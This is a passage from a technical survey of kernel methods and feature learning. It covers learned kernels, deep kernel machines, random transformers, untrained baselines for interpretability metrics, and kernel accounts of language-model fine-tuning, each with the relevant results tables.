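Expanding the square reduces the Gaussian average to $-2\,(\mathbb E[XY])^2$, which is zero unless $X$ and $Y$ are linearly correlated. If $X$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability and $Y=X^2-\tfrac23$, the Gaussian average is 0 and the Laplace average is $-4/81$, so only the Laplace kernel can detect from this starting point that $X$ matters. The two kernels differ in which features they can learn, although both can approximate any reasonable function.

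Neither kernel can begin learning a pure interaction such as XOR if its weights start at zero, because the weight on $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ has some weight, and vice versa. Similarly, a network with small initial weights gets no early signal from a pure parity. RFMs avoid this by starting with equal weight on every coordinate. The theory assumes unlimited data and does not follow any particular algorithm, so it cannot predict how many examples an RFM needs.

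### Training a kernel on an estimate of its test error

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, adapt a much richer kernel, the empirical NTK of a small network. They adjust the network's weights by gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but they never use the network's output. Instead they minimise an estimate of the test error that kernel regression with this NTK would have. The estimate is the *kernel alignment risk estimator*, or KARE, which Arthur Jacot and co-workers introduced in 2020:

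$$\mathrm{KARE} = \frac{\tfrac1n\,y^\top\big(\tfrac1n K+zI\big)^{-2}y}{\Big(\tfrac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(\tfrac1n K+zI)^{-1}\big]\Big)^2}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by $z^2$ turns the top into the mean squared error on the training examples and the bottom into $(1-d_K/n)^2$, where $d_K$ is the kernel's effective dimension, as in the Nyström method. Suppose the labels are $\pm1$ and the training error is 0.01. An effective dimension of $0.9n$ then gives an estimated test error of $0.01/0.1^2=1$, no better than always predicting zero, while $0.5n$ gives $0.01/0.5^2=0.04$. Minimising KARE therefore favours kernels that fit the labels with a low effective dimension.

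Schwab and colleagues trained models on 1,000 handwritten sevens and nines, and separately on 1,000 particle collisions from the Higgs dataset. With the best ridge penalty, the kernel trained with KARE had a lower test error than both the ordinary trained network and that network's after-kernel. This supports the idea that a kernel method can learn features at least as useful as a network's. But the kernels benefited from a tuned penalty, while the listed settings for the network include none. The comparison also omits regression with the kernel at its starting weights, which would show how much the learned features contributed.

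On the 121 tabular tasks, NTK-KARE averaged 85.5%, after-kernels 85.1% and RFMs 85.4%. Schwab and colleagues report the highest test accuracy over their grid of settings for the two tangent kernels, NTK-KARE and after-kernels. This inflates both figures, so NTK-KARE's small lead over RFMs is not meaningful. Its lead over after-kernels is more meaningful because both results were selected in the same way. The network's 79.4% comes from the earlier RFM study, so the benchmark does not compare NTK-KARE with a network trained under the same conditions.

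### Deep kernel machines

An RFM learns one linear transformation of the input, while a deep network learns features in every layer. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives kernels that also learn features in every layer, using infinite-width limits in which the features keep changing. On two CIFAR-10 classes, these adaptive kernels had lower test loss than the lazy kernels of the same two-layer architecture, except over a narrow range of small training sets, where they overfitted. Both kernels describe infinitely wide networks, so random starting weights cannot explain the difference. However, the task is much smaller than full CIFAR-10.

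*Deep kernel machines* use another such limit and can handle larger datasets. They keep no features or weights, only a *Gram matrix* $G^\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, which is the table of similarities between examples at that layer. For the NNGP kernel, a fixed formula $K(\cdot)$ computes each Gram matrix from the one below, and the labels have no influence. The reason is that in the usual limit every additional neuron strengthens the pull towards the untrained similarities, while the influence of the labels stays the same. A deep kernel machine increases the labels' influence along with the width. The Gram matrices then become parameters that one chooses to maximise

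$$\log P(Y\,|\,G^L) \;-\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nu\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathcal N\big(0,G^\ell\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N\big(0,K(G^{\ell-1})\big)\Big).$$

The first term rewards a final Gram matrix that predicts the labels $Y$ well. The others penalise each layer for departing from its untrained formula, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Raising one eigenvalue of a Gram matrix by a factor $r$ adds $\tfrac12(r-1-\ln r)$ to the divergence. If $\nu=1$, making the label pattern's eigenvalue ten times larger is worthwhile only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 3.3. As $\nu$ goes to infinity, the Gram matrices cannot depart from their untrained formulas, and the model becomes an NNGP.

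A convolutional Gram matrix has a row for every position in every image, or 51.2 million rows for the CIFAR-10 training set. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) replaces it with a small learned matrix for a few hundred or thousand *inducing points* per layer. These have the same role as Nyström centres, but they are artificial and adjusted during training. They have no image layout, so the model also learns how to combine them into patches for the convolutions. The largest version had up to 2,048 inducing points per layer and took 77 GPU hours to train, compared with about 508 for computing the ten-layer Myrtle kernel. It reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10, against 91.2% for the best fixed kernel.

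Not every learned kernel reaches this level. Milsom and colleagues list earlier kernel methods with trainable parameters that scored between 68% and 90%, all below the best fixed kernel.

Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, then raised the accuracy to 94.5%. During training, they replaced each learned Gram matrix with a random matrix that equals it on average, which discourages overfitting much as randomly switching off neurons does in a network. They also used lower numerical precision, which made training about five times faster and let them train for 1,200 epochs. They compared the result with networks of the same 20-layer residual architecture, trained either with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, or with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and weight decay.

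| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.7% | 72.1% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Network trained with Adam | 94.6% | 74.1% |
| Network trained with SGD | 95.4% | 79.4% |

The kernel machine matches the network trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 and beats it on CIFAR-100, but it trails the network trained with SGD by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. Milsom and colleagues trained the kernel machine with Adam too, and found that SGD was less stable for it.

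### How much of the improvement comes from learned features

Accuracy rose from 91.2% with a fixed NNGP kernel to 94.5% with a deep kernel machine, and Milsom and colleagues conclude that missing representation learning is increasingly likely to be the main reason NNGP kernels fall behind networks. But the two models also differ in several other ways. The fixed kernel has the Myrtle architecture, while the deep kernel machine has a residual one. The fixed kernel also used twenty altered copies of each image, and its accuracy was still rising at that number. The 2023 machine trained for 200 epochs with random crops and flips, so it could use up to 200 versions of each image, though with fewer kinds of alteration.

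The ablations show that training choices matter a lot. Without the random Gram matrices, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.7%, and with 200 epochs instead of 1,200 it fell to 93.5%. More than half of the 3.3-point lead over the fixed kernel appeared between the 2023 and 2024 versions, both of which learn features. This later gain is still relevant to feature learning, because the added noise regularises the learned Gram matrices and longer training gives them more time to adapt. Neither change has a direct equivalent for a fixed kernel.

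The most direct ablation is in the 2023 paper, where Milsom and colleagues varied the penalty $\nu$ and left the architecture, augmentation and optimiser unchanged:

| Penalty $\nu$ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Gram matrices frozen) | 72.2% | 53.7% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 89.5% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 65.9% |

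Learning the Gram matrices instead of freezing them adds 36 points on CIFAR-10. But the frozen model is much worse than a properly solved fixed kernel, since the plain pooled NNGP kernel of Lee and colleagues reached 78% without augmentation. On MNIST, the frozen model scores 20 points less than a linear classifier on the pixels. Fixed features alone cannot explain such poor results, and the most likely cause is the approximation, which had at most 512 inducing points per layer in these runs. Learned Gram matrices seem to work much better with few inducing points, as a version with only 16 to 64 per layer, trained for twice as long, still reached 83.2%. The 36-point gain therefore includes both the benefit of learned features and the reduced harm from a poor approximation.

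Milsom and colleagues varied the number of inducing points only for models that learn their Gram matrices. Varying it with the matrices frozen would show how much accuracy the fixed version can recover. A full solve of the fixed kernel for the same residual architecture, using the same augmented images, would be a better test. If that kernel's accuracy stayed near 91%, most of the remaining difference would have to come from learning the Gram matrices. If it reached 93% or 94%, architecture and augmentation would explain most of the rise that Milsom and colleagues attribute to representation learning.

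## Untrained and pretrained language models as reference points

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, an *embedding* layer turns each token into a vector and adds another vector for its position. Intermediate layers process these vectors, and an *unembedding* layer (the readout) turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Developers usually pretrain such a model on a large amount of text and then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a particular task.

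A baseline can take its initial features from random or pretrained weights. With random weights, the gap between the baseline and the trained model includes everything the model learned, while with pretrained weights it includes only what fine-tuning added.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the intermediate layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the readout. In models with two layers of width 1,024, the trained weights were 0.4% to 2.4% of the total. The models had to add two numbers modulo 199, find the value that followed a given marker in a list, add two ten-digit numbers, and decide whether a string of parentheses was balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts.

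| Task | Readout only | Embeddings only | Embeddings and readout | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval from a list | 17.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

Only the model in the first column is a random feature model. The transformer computes $U\,F(E(x))$, where $E$ is the embedding, $F$ the frozen layers and $U$ the readout. Training $E$ on the labels changes the input to $F$, and so changes every feature that $F$ outputs. A "random transformer" in this sense has trained first and last layers and a random middle. Its perfect scores show how much a random middle can do, but not that the tasks need no feature learning.

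In a network trained on addition modulo 199, the embeddings arrange the numbers around circles. If the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/199$, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums that differ by 199 land at the same angle. Since $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, products of the coordinates are enough to find the sum. Random embeddings put the 199 numbers in unrelated directions. A readout fitted to them got 48% of the training pairs right but did no better than chance on new pairs.

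The readout-only results may be somewhat too low because Zhong and Andreas fitted the readout with a fixed number of gradient steps and used only 1,024 features.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) studies what a transformer with one attention layer and entirely random weights can do when only its inputs are chosen. It proves that some sequence of vectors, placed in front of the input, makes this transformer reconstruct a standard kernel estimator, which averages known labels, counting those with inputs more similar to the new one more heavily. The data enter through the added vectors, and the network's weights stay fixed.

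### Where random layers fall short

Random transformers are much worse than fully trained ones at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas generated 262,144 random associations, each mapping a pair of numbers to a third number. A fully trained transformer of width 128 learned 80.5% of them, while a random one learned 4.5%. The random transformer had fewer weights to train, but it also stored less in each, 0.4 bits compared with 2.9.

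On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained one. These losses are equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 14 and about 4 equally likely tokens, respectively. A fully trained model of width 32 had a fourteenth as many trained weights as the random one and did about as well. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

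Zhong and Andreas attribute both the successes and the failures to *subspace selection*. Training the embeddings confines the hidden vectors to a few dimensions in which the random layers already compute something useful. To test this, they had random transformers imitate other small networks. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 32, which suggests the method works only for computations that fit in a few dimensions.

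Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze smaller parts of the transformer to find out which need training. In an attention layer, each position compares its *query* vector with the *key* vectors of earlier positions and collects information from the positions whose keys match. One of their models kept the weights that produce queries and keys random. Another replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that does not depend on the text. All the other weights were trained.

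| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia | Loss on educational web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Random query and key weights | 97.0% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11.2% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Random query and key weights do little harm because the queries and keys also depend on the layer's input vectors, which training can adjust. With fixed mixing, training cannot adapt the attention pattern, and the model fails at retrieval. The fixed-mixing model still did as well as the fully trained one on ten-digit addition and on classifying reviews. As with the trained embeddings, the frozen part of the model can look unimportant because the rest of the network learns to compensate for it.

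Models with random middle layers fail completely on some tasks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares a frozen random transformer with six frozen layers from the pretrained model Gemma 4 31B. The pretrained layers did better at copying, addition and predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule. On the automaton, the random transformer's training loss was still no better than guessing after 50,000 steps.

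### Interpretability scores need an untrained baseline

Accuracy is an indirect measure of features, so interpretability researchers try to find the features themselves. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train on the internal vectors of a language model. It approximates each vector $x$ by a sum

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\,d_j ,$$

in which only a few of the coefficients $z_j$ differ from zero. The directions $d_j$ are its candidates for the model's features, and each $z_j$ is called a *latent*. To check whether a latent means anything, a language model reads passages in which it is active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The better these predictions are, the higher the latent's *automated interpretability score*.

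In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of every token's embedding.

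In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version outscored the random one more clearly in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier finding that the scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

One likely reason is that text already has the structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then a random layer $W$ turns it into $Wx=(WD)z$, a sum with the same sparse coefficients but different directions. Heap and colleagues found evidence in toy models that random networks preserve this structure and may strengthen it, but they leave open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in transformers.

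Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the random and trained models when they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Most latents in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while the spread in trained models grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, so it can score highly even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, without concluding that they find nothing real.

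The same reasoning applies to any measure $M$ of learned features. Training contributed $M(\text{trained})-M(\text{untrained})$, and the first term alone can be large even for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this comparison for *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Probes on the pretrained language model BERT easily beat random guessing, but their advantage over probes on randomised copies of BERT was smaller, and in one experiment it was significant only in the middle layers. For sentiment, the advantage over randomised copies grew towards the later layers, and in a test of whether a model represents geographical location, the final layers were far ahead of the random baseline.

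### Random parts in the autoencoder itself

A high score can also come from the measuring tool. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. They found that these autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

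The near match comes mostly from the mildest of their three baselines, which lets each direction $d_j$ move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. This restriction is weak, because a unit vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional model they used typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal while staying "near" its random start.

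Completely frozen directions did worse. They explained 58% of the variance in the model's internal vectors, compared with 79% with the mild restriction and 85% with full training. They also scored about 0.6 on editing facts. Frozen directions matched full training on one test, which predicts a concept such as sentiment from a single latent. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often track the concept by chance.

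Korznikov and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders train lazily, because the loss stops falling early, while the directions they learn are still close to their starting values. They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, even when those features exist.

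### Fine-tuning compared with a kernel at the pretrained weights

For a pretrained model, the natural baseline is kernel regression with the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) compared this baseline with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. The 14 tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most experiments used 16 or 64 training examples per class.

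Each task has two setups. The standard one puts a new classification layer on top of the model. The other adds a *prompt*, which turns the task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, the model reads the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the relative scores of "great" and "terrible" give the answer. Using a prompt also makes it possible to add the pretrained model's own output to the kernel's prediction. A linearised network keeps this output as an offset.

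These are the accuracies with 64 examples per class. The second column is the pretrained model with the prompt, before any fine-tuning.

| Task | Pretrained | Fine-tuned, prompt | Kernel, prompt | Fine-tuned, no prompt | Kernel, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 86.2% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| Opinion phrases (MPQA) | 68.2% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 74.9% |
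| Question types (TREC) | 27.4% | 93.2% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 81.9% |

The kernel matches fine-tuning on both kinds of review when it has a prompt, but falls 8 to 10 points behind without one. On question types, the prompt makes the kernel worse. Malladi and colleagues point out that this prompt is little more than a colon, which gives the model almost no information about the task.

Equal accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning was lazy, so Malladi and colleagues also tested whether the linearised model achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. The kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning's accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently passed all the tests. The team chose the thresholds by hand, and the one for kernel change is generous, since tripling every entry would only just reach it.

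Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the new task a special case of pretraining, so the model starts close to the right answers and needs only small changes to its weights. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' criterion that training is lazier when the initial error $\|f_0-y\|$ is smaller.

Tasks that compare two sentences do not fit this explanation well. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the pretrained model was at chance, yet the kernel reached 67.3% against 72.8% for fine-tuning. On MNLI, which has three possible relations between two sentences, the pretrained model was well above chance, yet the kernel reached only 60.4% against 68.7% for fine-tuning. The kernel passes the 10% rule on QNLI and fails it on MNLI, although the two results are close.

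The kernel's match with fine-tuning may also depend on having few examples. With 512 examples per class, the kernel was still within a point of fine-tuning on SST-2. On a version of the task with five grades of sentiment, the two tied at 64 examples per class, but the kernel was 3.7 points behind at 512.

### Making fine-tuning lazy on purpose

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, accept that fine-tuning is not always close to linear and show how to force it to be. They add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. For squared error, they prove that after training time $t$

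$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \;\le\; 2L\,\|f_0-y\|\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. Without the penalty, the last factor is simply $t$ and grows without end. With it, the factor never exceeds $1/\lambda$. A second theorem limits the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linearisation, though that limit still grows with training time. Too large a penalty also hurts accuracy, because the weights cannot move far enough to learn the task.

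If someone fine-tunes with such a penalty, a small gap to the kernel may be due to the penalty rather than the task. Researchers are also applying the kernel view to larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) uses it to analyse fine-tuning and tests laziness on LLaMA-3-8B, which has over 60 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base.

A small gap in these experiments means that fine-tuning added few useful features to those the model already had. It is not evidence against feature learning in pretraining, because the baseline kernel is computed from the gradients of the pretrained network. The kernel is therefore an after-kernel with respect to pretraining and already includes any features learned then. To measure what pretraining contributed, one could compare this kernel with one from the same architecture at random weights, on the same few examples.

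### The transfer argument

Pretraining is also the basis of a well-known argument against the NTK as a theory of real networks. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a network in the NTK limit learns no features, but pretraining is useful because the features it learns carry over to other tasks. In the paper's experiment with word embeddings, the embeddings from networks that learn features separated the names of American cities from those of states, while the embeddings from the NTK limit stayed essentially random.

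The offset formula for linearised networks shows what such a network could still transfer. Suppose it has learned a first task perfectly and computes $f_A$, and the target of the second task is $f_B$. Its kernel is the same as before pretraining. Training on the second task therefore fits the difference $f_B-f_A$ with the old kernel and adds $f_A$ back. If the new examples are enough to learn a fraction $c$ of any target, the squared error is

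$$(1-c)^2\,\|f_B-f_A\|^2 \quad\text{instead of}\quad (1-c)^2\,\|f_B\|^2$$

without pretraining. For two targets of size 1 with correlation $\rho$, $\|f_B-f_A\|^2 = 2-2\rho$, so pretraining helps only if $\rho$ is above one half. If the second task is the first with all labels reversed, pretraining makes the error four times as large, while a network with learned features would only have to reverse its readout. Scaling $f_A$ by the best factor avoids the harm, but a correlation of 0.3 then reduces the error by just 9%. And if the new task has different classes, so that one replaces the readout, nothing transfers at all.

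A feature can be a sum over many neurons, and such a sum can change a lot even if each neuron hardly changes. This does not make transfer possible, because the tangent kernel determines how the network learns the next task, and in the limit that kernel stays fixed.

Another reply is that a large random network may already contain useful features, and Zhong and Andreas's results with random transformers give this some support. But the network has these features without pretraining, so they cannot explain why pretraining helps.

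The more serious limitation is that the infinite-width limit in the argument depends on how one scales the weights. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* itself derives other scalings under which infinitely wide networks do learn features, and *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) studies transfer in that setting. The argument therefore rules out the strict NTK limit as a description of pretraining, but it does not rule out lazy fine-tuning afterwards, which Malladi and colleagues observed on many of their tasks.

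More feature learning does not always improve transfer either. Chou and colleagues found that very strong feature learning on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.
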